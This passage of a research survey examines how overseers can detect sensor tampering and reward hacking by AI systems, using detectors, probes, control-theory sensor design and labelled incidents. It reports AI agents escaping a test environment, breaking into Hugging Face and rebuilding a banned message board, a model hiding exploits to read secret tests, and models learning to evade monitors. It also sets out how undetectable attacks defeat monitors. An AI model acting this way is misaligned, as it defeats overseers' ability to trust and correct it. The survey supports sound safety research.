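*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) takes a more mechanistic approach and tries to detect hacking by measuring how much reasoning a model needs to get its reward. One of its tests simulates deployment with loopholes similar to those the model met in training, so that test doesn't show whether the measure would also expose a very different loophole.

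An overseer could also skip special training and ask a general-purpose language model to judge each transcript. The best of six models tested by Quan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.962 across all the collections. But the four strongest judges with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, where agents use tools over many steps. These two collections differ from the rest in several ways, including length and the mix of hacks, so it is unclear what caused the drop.

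Judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare runs. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave judges groups of coding runs and found that hacks were easier to detect when more of the runs in a group were honest. Honest runs are often the only reliable data an overseer has, so this result supports learning what normal runs look like, at least for hacks that a judge can follow in the transcript.

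### Whether models notice interference with their own output

The detectors above examine a model from outside, but a model might also notice unfamiliar interference by itself. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested this by altering models' text as they wrote it. Whenever a model produced the word "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. The experiment covered 19 open-weight models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each answered 100 factual questions with each of 101 substitutes, making 10,100 trials per model.

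Cetoli measured the models' surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gave to the word or word fragment it produced. Average surprisal over the eight fragments after each substitution was higher than in an undisturbed answer for every model, by 0.06 to 0.54, so the typical probability of a fragment was 6% to 42% lower.

The models' replies were less informative. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer (a reply could do both). Between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place, but fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced. One model, asked how many letters the English alphabet has, wrote that there are 26 letters in "doormat" and blamed a typo in the user's question. Others apologised for a mistake of their own or claimed to have been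 playful.

The equal-odds argument helps explain these excuses. A typo and a substitution are about equally likely to produce a single stray word, and typos are far more common in training text, so a typo is the reasonable guess. But the same unrelated word in place of "the" six times in one reply is strong evidence of substitution, and the models still almost never drew that conclusion.

The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models detected anything. A nonsense word makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict, whoever put it there. The size of the rise also didn't match how often the models commented on the odd word. The model with the largest rise commented on it in only 13% of its replies, while the one that commented most often had a rise of only 0.18. A probe that responded to surprisal would probably respond to ordinary mistakes too.

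In other experiments, researchers ask models directly whether something has been altered. Cetoli cites Jack Lindsey (2025), who altered models' activations and found that the models had some ability to notice, including a partial ability to tell their own output from inserted text. Two other groups changed models' written reasoning and then asked the models whether anyone had altered it. Detection rates were modest. Such questions can exaggerate a model's ability, because models tend to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would detect every alteration but also raise a false alarm whenever nothing had been altered.

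These experiments bear on sensor tampering only to the extent that a model's output resembles a sensor. The two are similar in that a model reads its earlier words back as input and relies on them as a record of what it has written, so a substitution corrupts that record. But the model also has the results of its earlier computation, which favoured "the", and could in principle compare them with the word it reads back. The vault's predictor has no second record of the diamond. A looped video also imitates success, unlike a stray "canoe". For both reasons, noticing the substitution should be easier than noticing a good forgery.

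However, the poor results don't establish that models would miss tampering with cameras. Nobody told these models to watch for interference, all of them were small enough to run on one graphics card, and several ran in a compressed form. Activations also resemble sensors even less than output does, because they are part of the process that interprets the readings, so altering them disrupts the interpretation rather than falsifying the readings.

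### Reading out knowledge without labels

An overseer might be able to read from a model's activations something that the model registers but doesn't report. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect one true detail of a crime among several invented ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The paper uses the options of a multiple-choice question in place of the crime details. For each question the model can answer, Dingeto subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the correct one. Averaging these differences across questions gives a direction along which "recognised" options stand out.

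When eight models were prompted to answer falsely, this method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ten questions were enough to find a usable direction in one model. Fitting the direction only to differences between the options, without the correct answers, was nearly as accurate, at 81% instead of 83% on general-knowledge questions and 79% instead of 85% on cybersecurity. The correct answers still helped to choose among several candidate directions.

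The method is attractive for detecting sensor tampering because the overseer would need only questions with known answers, and no examples of tampering. After training removed a model's knowledge of a subject, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions it had never been able to answer. The method would likewise find nothing if the predictor had no information about the tampering, as with etheric interference.

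The correct answers in these quizzes are also what well-informed people believe, so the results can't show whether the direction tracks the truth or human opinion. This is ARC's problem of telling a direct translator from a human simulator.

### What makes a kind of tampering new

Detectors can recognise some tampering that was absent from their training data. Tampering can be more or less new, though, and two of the experiments suggest a way to measure how new it is. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing*, detection carried over well between kinds of hack that had similar internal representations, but poorly to code gaming, which formed a separate cluster. Johnston and colleagues compared the distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations with the total spread of the activations. When the squared distance was less than 1% of the total variance, no detector did well, and when it was more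 than 10%, few did badly.

This would be a useful warning sign, but computing it requires examples of the new kind of tampering. An overseer who has only honest cases and old methods of tampering can't tell whether the next method will form its own cluster or resemble the rewritten checkers in Countdown-Code, which a detector trained on other hacks ranked almost perfectly. The average over known kinds is a poor guide, because the score on School of Reward Hacks fell by 0.14 in an experiment where the average rose.

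The experiments also don't test the case that Christiano and the commenter disagree about. In the tests on new kinds of hack, no predictor had to forecast what a set of sensors would show, and a person could usually recognise the hack by reading the transcript. In ACE's tests on the vault, the predictor did forecast the sensors, but it had trained on the same methods of tampering that appeared in the tests. A decisive experiment would remove a whole family of tampering methods from the training data of both the predictor and the detector. It would check that the predictor still forecasts good readings when someone uses one of those methods, and then measure whether the detector can distinguish these cases from real success.

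## Whether sensor design can replace examples of tampering

An overseer who can't rely on a detector to recognise new tampering methods could improve the sensors instead. With enough sensors of different kinds, a false picture of the vault should contradict at least one of them, whatever method produced it. Control engineers have proved exact versions of this claim for simplified models of power grids, water networks and factories. The proofs require no examples of tampering, but they require other information that the vault's owner may not have.

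### Making tampering harder than the task

Writing for ARC, Christiano considers what developers could do if nobody can distinguish tampering from success by examining the predictor's internals. One fallback is to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task, so that a search for good-looking plans usually finds one that does the task before one that fools the sensors. Developers would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and have people try to fool them. Christiano thinks it would be very hard for a human rebellion today to succeed without leaving any trace.

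He gives several reasons for hope. Other AI systems could help humans design the sensors and look for weaknesses. The sensors only have to provide enough evidence to settle a debate about whether tampering could have produced a particular record, rather than detect tampering by themselves. The judge can also reject any plan with oddities that the system could have avoided. Finally, many of the most worrying plans delegate the tampering to another agent, and overseers can watch for attempts to build or recruit one.

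One of ARC's two main doubts about this approach is that it depends on what the predictor has learned to count as a sensor reading. If the predictor counts whatever ends up in a dataset in a datacentre as a reading, a system that seizes the datacentre can rewrite every reading, however good the cameras are. Past data can't show whether the predictor has learned this definition or the intended one, because the camera's output and the stored file have always matched.

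The other doubt is that the most capable AI systems would all tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage would prevent them. Christiano fears that a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset this balance of power, though he admits that his unease is vague and that careful analysis of the risks might dispel it.

### Sensors that only deliberate tampering can fool

A less demanding fallback is to harden the sensors until nobody can fool them by accident, and hope that a planner able to fool them on purpose could also recognise the tampering. ARC considers both steps difficult, especially the second.

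Hardening the sensors also has a limit, because building another agent that tries to fool them always remains a simple option. Christiano doesn't think this rules the approach out. That agent would have to tamper deliberately, so an efficient way of recognising the tampering would still exist. In practice, though, an overseer might have to find it inside a machine that the AI system built and the overseer has never examined.

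Neither fallback specifies how hard is hard enough. Control engineering offers one measure, the number of sensors that an attacker has to corrupt.

### Three thermometers

An attack on a system's sensors is undetectable if the same readings could have come from a run without any attack. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write this condition as

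$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all times } t,$$

where $y$ stands for the readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$ for two possible starting states, and $u$ for the attack. It resembles the equal-odds argument, since both explanations fit the data perfectly. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power, so their guarantees don't rely on the attacker's ignorance.

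Suppose three perfectly accurate thermometers measure the temperature of one room. What their readings reveal depends on how many of them an attacker could have corrupted:

| Readings | At most one corrupted | At most two corrupted | Possibly all three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | It is 20 degrees | It is 20 degrees | The temperature is unknown |
| 20, 20, 35 | Tampering; it is 20 degrees | Tampering; it is 20 or 35 degrees | Tampering; the temperature is unknown |

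An attacker who controls two of three thermometers can't make all three show the same false temperature, because the third will still show the true one. But the owner may be unable to tell which thermometer is right. With three thermometers, the owner can therefore detect tampering with two of them but correct for tampering with only one.

In general, the owner can detect an attack on up to $s$ sensors if the remaining sensors still determine the system's state after any $s$ are removed. To recover the true state as well, the remaining sensors must still determine it after any $2s$ are removed.

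Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, prove the rule for correction. In their model, the state $x$ and the readings $y$ follow

$$x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = Cx^{(t)} + e^{(t)}.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the system changes, and $C$ describes what each sensor measures. The attack $e$ can add any number at all to the reading of a corrupted sensor. The owner can correct for $q$ corrupted sensors after $T$ readings exactly when, for every nonzero $z$,

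$$\big|\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\big| > 2q.$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and the left side counts the sensors that would register this difference at some point. If only $2q$ sensors would register it, they can be split into two groups of $q$. The same readings could then come from one state with the first group corrupted or from the other state with the second group corrupted, and nobody could tell which.

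*Linear system security* (2017) uses a "security index", the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must corrupt to avoid detection. In one example, a system with seven sensors has an index of 5, so an attacker must corrupt at least five sensors to stay undetected and at least three to prevent correction.

The index can be much lower than the number of sensors. Suppose a scale and ten cameras monitor the diamond, and a thief leaves a glass copy that looks identical but weighs less. Only the scale registers the difference, so the thief has to corrupt only one of the eleven sensors. Adding another hundred cameras wouldn't help. If the copy also has the right weight, the thief doesn't have to corrupt any sensor.

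### What the guarantee depends on

These results hold for any method of corrupting a sensor, because Fawzi and colleagues assume nothing about the false readings and only limit how many sensors the attacker controls. They reject building a separate test for each way a system can fail, as engineers looking for ordinary faults often do, because the number of possible failures can be very large. A new way of hacking one thermometer is therefore as easy to detect as a familiar one, and sensor design does replace examples of tampering as long as the attacker controls few enough sensors.

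However, the limit on the number of corrupted sensors is an assumption about tampering methods, and an owner who has never encountered a method can't be sure how many sensors it will corrupt. Three thermometers wired to one recorder offer no protection against someone who hacks the recorder. In Fawzi and colleagues' model, an attack on the link between a sensor and its receiver counts as an attack on the sensor, so a single act can corrupt every sensor that shares a link. Christiano's datacentre is an extreme case of this. Etheric interference, the commenter's example of an effect that nobody knows about, would also defeat any number of cameras if it affected them all.

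The theorem also requires that the owner know $A$ and $C$, that the system be linear, that the readings be free of noise, and that the attacker control the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider the last condition realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation that estimates the state. Noise can hide small changes made by an attacker. If thermometers that haven't been tampered with often differ by half a degree, altering a reading by a quarter of a degree won't stand out.

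### Checking the readings over time

The readings at each moment may look normal even though their sequence is impossible. For example, if an oven can heat up by at most one degree a second, readings of 20 and 80 degrees are each plausible, but not one second apart. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a monitor static if it checks each moment separately and dynamic if it also uses the laws that govern how the system changes.

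The difference between static and dynamic monitors matters most when an attacker interferes with the process but leaves the sensors alone. A static monitor can never detect this, because the sensors correctly report a state that would be possible without an attack. A dynamic monitor often can, because the attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the physics at every moment. But it can still miss an attack that alters both the process and the measurements. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed one that steals water from a reservoir in a simulated network without being detected.

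A dynamic monitor might catch a thief while the diamond is moving, but it can't detect the theft once a perfect copy is in place and every sensor shows what it would show for the real diamond.

### Random signals that honest readings must follow

Owners can also test their sensors actively. Suppose the vault's owner switches a lamp on or off at random each minute. Live footage will show the same pattern of light, but the chance that a recording from another night matches it for 20 minutes is about one in a million ($1/2^{20}$). Engineers call this technique watermarking when they add small random signals to a machine's commands and check that the sensors respond. It can expose a replayed recording even if nobody has tried to replay one before.

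The lamp wouldn't expose the glass copy, which reflects the lamplight much as the diamond does, or a program that edits only the part of the live footage that shows the pedestal. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear systems, where the effects of the test signal and the attack add up. An attack that is undetectable without the signal is therefore also undetectable with it, and the attacker can design the attack without knowing the signal. Replay is easier to catch because it discards the live reading.

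Watermarking normally requires a model of the system. Dai, He and colleagues try to avoid this in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification* by randomly varying the setpoints, which are the controller's target values. If the target level in a tank rises slightly, a level sensor that hasn't been tampered with should soon show a rise. Only the controller and the operators' console have access to these random changes, so an attacker who controls a sensor doesn't know what readings to fake.

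For a simple linear process, Dai and colleagues prove that a sensor can pass two statistical tests in the long run only if its average squared distortion is zero. The process is

$$x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k + w_{k+1},$$

where $x_k$ is the true value, $u_k$ is the control signal with the random changes included, and $w_{k+1}$ is noise. The tests check whether the sensor's reports respond to the random changes by the right amount and leave only ordinary noise unexplained.

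This appears to conflict with Pasqualetti and colleagues' result, but an average can hide a lie. Suppose the sensor reports $r_k = x_k + d_k$. The part of the next report that the model doesn't explain is

$$r_{k+1} - ar_k - bu_k = w_{k+1} + (d_{k+1} - ad_k).$$

If each lie is $a$ times the one before it, the bracket is zero and only ordinary noise remains, whatever random signal the controller used. With $a = 1.1$, a lie of 0.01 degrees grows to more than one degree after 49 steps. The controller keeps the reported temperature on target while the real temperature drifts away. The only evidence is the initial jump of 0.01 degrees, which noise would easily hide in a short run and which has no effect on an average over an infinite one. If $a$ is less than 1, the lie shrinks, so the method is safer for processes that settle by themselves.

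### Learned detectors in a simulated chemical plant

Real plants are rarely linear, and their operators may not have an exact model of them, so Dai and colleagues also tested machine-learning detectors on a simulated chemical plant, with and without random changes to the setpoints. They trained the detectors only on data from normal operation (level 1 of data coverage), so every attack was novel.

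The attacks were of three types. Denial of service blocks the sensor, so the controller has to use an average of past readings. Replay sends real readings several hours late. Injection sends random values with a similar average and spread to the real ones. One experiment used nine attacks on the sensor for the level in the reactor, and another used 15 attacks on various sensors. The table gives the AUROC of TranAD, a neural network for detecting anomalies, averaged over the attacks of each type:

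| Attack | Reactor level, constant setpoint | Reactor level, varying setpoint | Various sensors, constant setpoints | Various sensors, varying setpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.559 | 0.566 |
| Replay | 0.871 | 0.985 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| Injection | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.546 | 0.638 |

Varying the setpoints helped most against attacks that replayed old readings of the reactor level, as one would expect from the lamp example. The average time to the first alarm in these attacks fell from 5.7 hours to 1.4, though this also depends on the alarm threshold. The changes raised running costs only from \$113.92 to \$113.94 an hour, or about 0.02%. The paper reports an increase of 2.42%, which doesn't match these figures.

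The results for other sensors are much less reassuring. Over all 15 attacks, the average AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.69. Detection improved for eleven attacks and got worse for four, and three attacks still scored below 0.5. For one blocked sensor in another part of the plant, the AUROC fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Two of the four attacks that became harder to detect were on a sensor that none of the seven varied setpoints directly controls.

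The choice of detector mattered more than the setpoints. With a constant setpoint, the three neural networks scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on the reactor-level attacks, while two simpler methods based on decision trees scored between 0.43 and 0.66. Good sensor data therefore didn't guarantee that a detector trained on normal operation would recognise an unfamiliar attack. The attacks were also crude, because none used a model of the plant to produce false readings that matched the other sensors.

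### Why a planner is a harder opponent

Dai and colleagues assume that the controller and actuators can be trusted and that only the sensors may be compromised. In the vault, however, the AI system is the controller. If the owner sends random changes through it, the system has access to those changes and can forge footage that shows the right response. The owner would have to use separate equipment both to make the changes and to check the response, and the system must not be able to observe the changes and edit the footage in time.

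A planner with an accurate predictor also resembles the attacker in Pasqualetti and colleagues' work. Their condition for an undetectable attack is that the readings match those of some honest run. If the planner searches for plans whose forecast readings look exactly like a safe night, every tampering plan it accepts meets this condition. An ordinary thief might corrupt two cameras and forget the scale, but the planner would reject that plan because its predictor would forecast a scale reading that contradicts the cameras.

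The guarantees should carry over best to AI systems that run something like a chemical plant, where engineers know much of the physics and can put some sensors on separate wiring that the system can't reach. They should carry over less well to a task such as earning a profit, because nobody has equations that link every possible business plan to the bank's records, the auditor's phone call and the money in the account. An owner can still add independent checks, but can't calculate how many of them a plan would have to corrupt.

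### A cryptographic tag on the diamond

One proposal is to give the diamond a chip that constantly sends signed, timestamped messages. Nobody can forge these messages without the chip's secret key, so an old recording or a fake video would lack a valid current message. But a thief could detach the chip, leave it in the vault and take the diamond. If the chip is too firmly attached to remove, the thief could cut off the piece of diamond that holds it and steal the rest. The owner could respond with more chips, or with fragile ones that break when someone cuts the stone.

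A more elaborate version puts the tag inside the diamond, powers it with light, and sends it queries by laser. The tag proves that it holds a secret without revealing it (a zero-knowledge proof), and a high-speed camera records its responses. A thief would have to extract the secret or reroute the signals to and from the tag between two frames to fool this system. Its proposer accepts that this is physically possible but expects that engineers could make it extremely hard.

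The tag can expose a glass copy, which the random lamp can't, because the copy has no secret and so can't respond. But a response proves only that something has the secret, and the link between the secret and an intact diamond depends on the engineering. One critic of the simpler chip pointed out that calling it impossible to tamper with assumes the conclusion, since an AI system might use physics that its designers don't know. The idea is also hard to extend to goals such as an honest profit or a patient's recovery, because nobody can put a secret key inside them.

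### Predicting sensors that nobody has installed

An overseer could check a plan against sensors that haven't been built. After installing real sensors of many kinds in randomly chosen places, the overseer could train a predictor to forecast a sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask what an X-ray machine behind the pedestal or a microphone under the floor would show. A plan would have to look good on a huge number of imaginary sensors as well as on the real ones.

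This is difficult because every sensor described in the training data was real. Given a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, a predictor that models its own situation might predict what the dataset would contain if someone entered that description, such as an error message or meaningless noise, rather than what the sensor would show if it existed.

Even a correct prediction of what a hypothetical X-ray machine would have shown might not reveal whether the diamond is still in the vault. If the AI system searches the vault and tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have found the X-ray machine too and made it show a diamond, so the correct prediction is a picture of a diamond. A related proposal keeps some real sensors secret and shows their readings only to the people who label the outcomes. It fails if the AI system notices those sensors or infers their locations from the owner's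 past behaviour.

An overseer could also wait until the plan is finished and ask another AI system for an experiment that would reveal any tampering. But the experiment might itself create evidence of tampering, even in a vault where none occurred. To allow for this, the overseer could treat a vault as suspicious only if a short experiment exposes a problem. Suppose that faking evidence of tampering takes 110 steps, and that exposing real tampering takes one step for every ten steps of tampering beyond the first 100. If a system tampered for 200 steps, exposing it takes 10, so the vault looks suspicious. If it tampered for 2,100 steps, exposing it takes 200, which is more than the 110 needed to fake evidence in an untouched vault, so the vault looks safer than an untouched one.

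One suggested way to fix the predictor is to edit its training data. An operator has a robotic arm disable a microphone, replaces the microphone with an identical new one, and has someone walk past. The operator then joins the recordings so that they seem to come from one microphone that kept working, and adds a special signal to mark the period of tampering. A forecast of silence after the arm's attack will be wrong, so training should favour a predictor that forecasts what an undamaged microphone would have picked up. This might work well for attacks that the operator knows how to stage. But the edited recordings are labelled examples of tampering, which the additional sensors were supposed to make unnecessary.

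## Whether labelling examples after discovery closes the gap

An owner who can't avoid needing labelled examples could collect them as tampering comes to light. The commenter who sees novel tampering as a limit on capability proposed this remedy. Written out in full, it is a loop. Suppose an AI system has swapped the diamond for a glass copy:

1. Notice an incident. A visiting jeweller remarks that the stone looks wrong.
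2. Establish the truth by independent means. The jeweller tests how well the stone conducts heat, which no sensor in the vault records.
3. Label the case. The owner marks the night of the swap as a fake positive and writes down how the tampering worked.
4. Find similar cases. The owner searches the records for other nights with the same arm movements.
5. Retrain the detector on all the labels.
6. Test on methods left out. For each known method in turn, the owner trains a detector on the others and measures how well it catches the missing one.

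Once someone catches a tampering method, the loop moves it to level 5 of data coverage (labelled cases of that method). Methods nobody has caught stay at level 4 at best, and the last step estimates how well the detector works on them.

### An affordable number of failures

Roger and colleagues make the best case for learning from failures. They argue that an overseer can tolerate some tampering, as long as the detection techniques eventually learn from it and reduce the proportion of tampering to zero.

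Suppose the system tampers ten times in the first month, and each monthly round of retraining removes 60% of the tampering that remains. The expected total over all months is then

$$10 + 4 + 1.6 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 17.$$

The owner comes out ahead if the system earns more than the value of 17 lost diamonds. This reasoning works only if no single case of tampering does irreparable harm and each round removes a share of all remaining tampering, including the kinds nobody has noticed.

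### Noticing a case and confirming it

Even when tampering leaves a trace outside the sensors it fools, someone has to understand what the trace means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how an organisation can fail to do this. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. The full investigation started only about seven weeks after the first signs.

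Delay matters because an AI system may continue to train on its fake positives. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that complex cheating of this type had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will usually have to judge an action within about a week for the judgement to be useful in training. A label that arrives after two months can still improve the detector, but by then the system may have trained on fake positives for two months.

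Confirming a suspected case is harder when tampering is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 good-looking nights are fake, and that a quick inspection catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the honest nights. The owner gets 90 correct labels and 999 wrong ones, so a detector trained on them would mostly learn to recognize honest nights that the inspection wrongly flags. A second inspection of the flagged nights, with the same accuracy and unrelated errors, would leave 81 correct labels and about 10 wrong ones. If both inspections make the same mistakes, the second doesn't remove any of the wrong labels.

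### A dispute over labels

People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about how to label it. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The task score is METR's sensor, and a model that cheats can score well on tasks it can't do.

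METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in some of its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

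The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Score for detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

The estimate depends heavily on the rule for scoring cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of equal length and appears to solve 12, four of them by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (8 of 20), 50% if the four attempts are excluded (8 of 16), and 60% if cheating counts as success (12 of 20). The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule, equal to their length under the second, and longer under the third. Excluding cheating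 attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and describes the misbehaviour as fairly overt. METR does not say in its summary how each case was found. It credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, since such training would push the model to hide its intentions. Even the lowest time-horizon estimate depends on METR having found the cheating, because every undetected case counts as a success and raises the estimate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

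A detector trained on these cases would learn METR's rules about forbidden strategies along with the facts. Another evaluator with different rules would need different labels for the same runs.

### Finding more cases in the records

One confirmed incident can lead to many labels. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI used what its investigators had learned to improve a monitor that reads the models' chains of thought. OpenAI then applied the monitor to earlier training runs and discovered that complex cheating had been increasing.

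The number of cases such a search finds depends on the detector. Anthropic (2026) lowered a published test score for its model Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detector flagged three more instances of cheating. The correction is tiny, but it shows that the earlier detector had missed cases.

Searching for similar cases mostly finds variations on a known method. An owner can also search where tampering is most likely, whatever the method. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed in their unauthorised channel during the incident. This fits Christiano's argument that a search for solutions turns up tampering when honest solutions are rare.

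If a task has no honest solution, any reported success is suspicious, even if the overseer can't tell how the system produced it. Anthropic has added one such test, a misconfigured security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. These tests work only if their designers are right that no honest solution exists, and they reveal only the methods that a system uses during the test.

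### Making tampering data in advance

Incidents may supply too few examples, and examples of the wrong kind. Roger and colleagues point out that training discourages an AI system from producing visible evidence of tampering. The result could be many real successes and complete fakes, but very few cases in which the sensors disagree, which are the cases their probe for evidence of tampering needs.

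One proposed way to make the missing data is to stage partial tampering, for instance by looping one camera and leaving the others alone. The people who staged it know what they did, so the truth is easy to establish.

The other way is to train the AI system to tamper, by penalising inconsistent readings less than usual, and to collect the plans it produces. Suppose two cameras and a scale monitor the diamond. The normal reward might be 1 if all three sensors show a diamond and 0 otherwise, while the modified reward gives a third of a point for each sensor that does. A plan that loops the footage from both cameras but doesn't tamper with the scale gets 0 under the normal reward and two-thirds under the modified one. Training with the modified reward would therefore produce many such partly successful plans. Roger and colleagues suggest doing this in a substitute environment where tampering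 causes less harm.

Staged examples contain only the methods that people think of, but a model might find others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides some evidence for this. EleutherAI built a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and fine-tuned models to exploit some of these kinds. GPT-OSS models then exploited the remaining kinds more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Qwen models did so significantly more often only when the prompt explicitly asked.

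A model that has learned some methods can therefore supply examples of others, although how readily it does so depends on the model. The experiment doesn't test whether a detector trained on these examples would recognise tampering by a deployed system. The model can't find attacks that the substitute environment doesn't simulate. If a simulated vault leaves out how magnets affect memory chips, training in it won't produce an example of that attack. Developers also have to contain the model, because its hacking may spread to exploits they didn't teach it.

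### Retraining on what was caught

The owner can use new labels only to improve the detector, or can also use the improved detector to penalise the AI system during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the second use in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model on coding problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. The model learned to cheat in the runs without a detector. They trained a probe on outputs from three of these runs, then repeated the runs using the probe to catch cheating.

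Cheating did not take hold in any of the repeated runs, and the probe also suppressed it in seven further runs that used the training data in a different order. Probes trained on less closely related data had failed to prevent cheating in most runs. This is good evidence that labels from caught cases help against the same method. All the runs had the same loophole, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would have stopped a new one. Research from 2025 and 2026 found that training a model against its own detector can reduce the unwanted behaviour but can also teach the model to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues found signs of evasion even in some runs where cheating did not take over.

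Retraining can also spread a problem that nobody has labelled. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that had learned in training to mention creatures. Developers then fine-tuned new models on those models' outputs, and the feedback loop left several models fixated on creatures. In the vault, an undiscovered fake positive could enter the next round of training as an example of honest success, and the new detector would learn to approve the method that produced it.

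The owner then needs a new cut-off between safe and suspicious scores. Roger and colleagues warn that their method of fitting two bell curves may work less well on real data, where the scores of each kind of positive could form several clusters. A cut-off that separates honest nights from looped videos may be wrong for glass copies.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes almost the whole loop in practice. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model broke limits on what it was allowed to do in ways that existing tests had not captured, such as getting around restrictions on external access to publish a result. Most of these actions did not involve tampering with sensors, but the method of learning from them is the same.

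OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. After restoring limited access, it observed no serious circumvention for several weeks.

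OpenAI also reports that improvements on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in normal use. This suggests that the training carried over to other cases, but OpenAI gives no numbers. The replay used known incidents, so it did not measure performance on methods left out of training. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour in advance.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Those agents had been running in evaluations without the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. The break-in therefore shows that a lesson from one setting offers little protection in another where nobody applies it, not that retraining had failed.

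The same incident gives a clearer example of agents finding a new method after a repair. In early July, OpenAI closed a known security hole and rebuilt the software that the agents had misused, which also wiped their unauthorised message board. Within days, agents had set up another board by a different method. OpenAI had not retrained the model, so the agents still had the same tendencies. This is evidence only about patching individual weaknesses, and retraining might have worked better.

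OpenAI calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. Like the replay, this test uses an incident that people already understand. OpenAI acknowledges that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and prioritises techniques that also work on unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased over successive production models. It suspects that updated training environments caused the improvement and offers some evidence for this, but it could not identify a single root cause of the incidents. Its pre-release audits had not revealed problems this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, and warns that reducing reward hacking is becoming harder.

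### How often the next case will be new

Good records let an owner estimate how often new methods will continue to appear. Suppose people have discovered 200 incidents and sorted them by method, and 30 methods appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule for judging how much a sample has missed, gives the probability that the next discovered incident uses a new method as

$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%,$$

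where $n$ is the number of incidents and $N_1$ is the number of methods seen once.

To understand the rule, take one of the 200 incidents away at random and look for its method among the other 199. The method will be missing only if the incident was one of the 30 single cases, which has a probability of 15%. The next incident should be in nearly the same position relative to the 200 before it. In symbols, if method $j$ accounts for a share $p_j$ of discovered incidents, then

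$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)^{n-1}.$$

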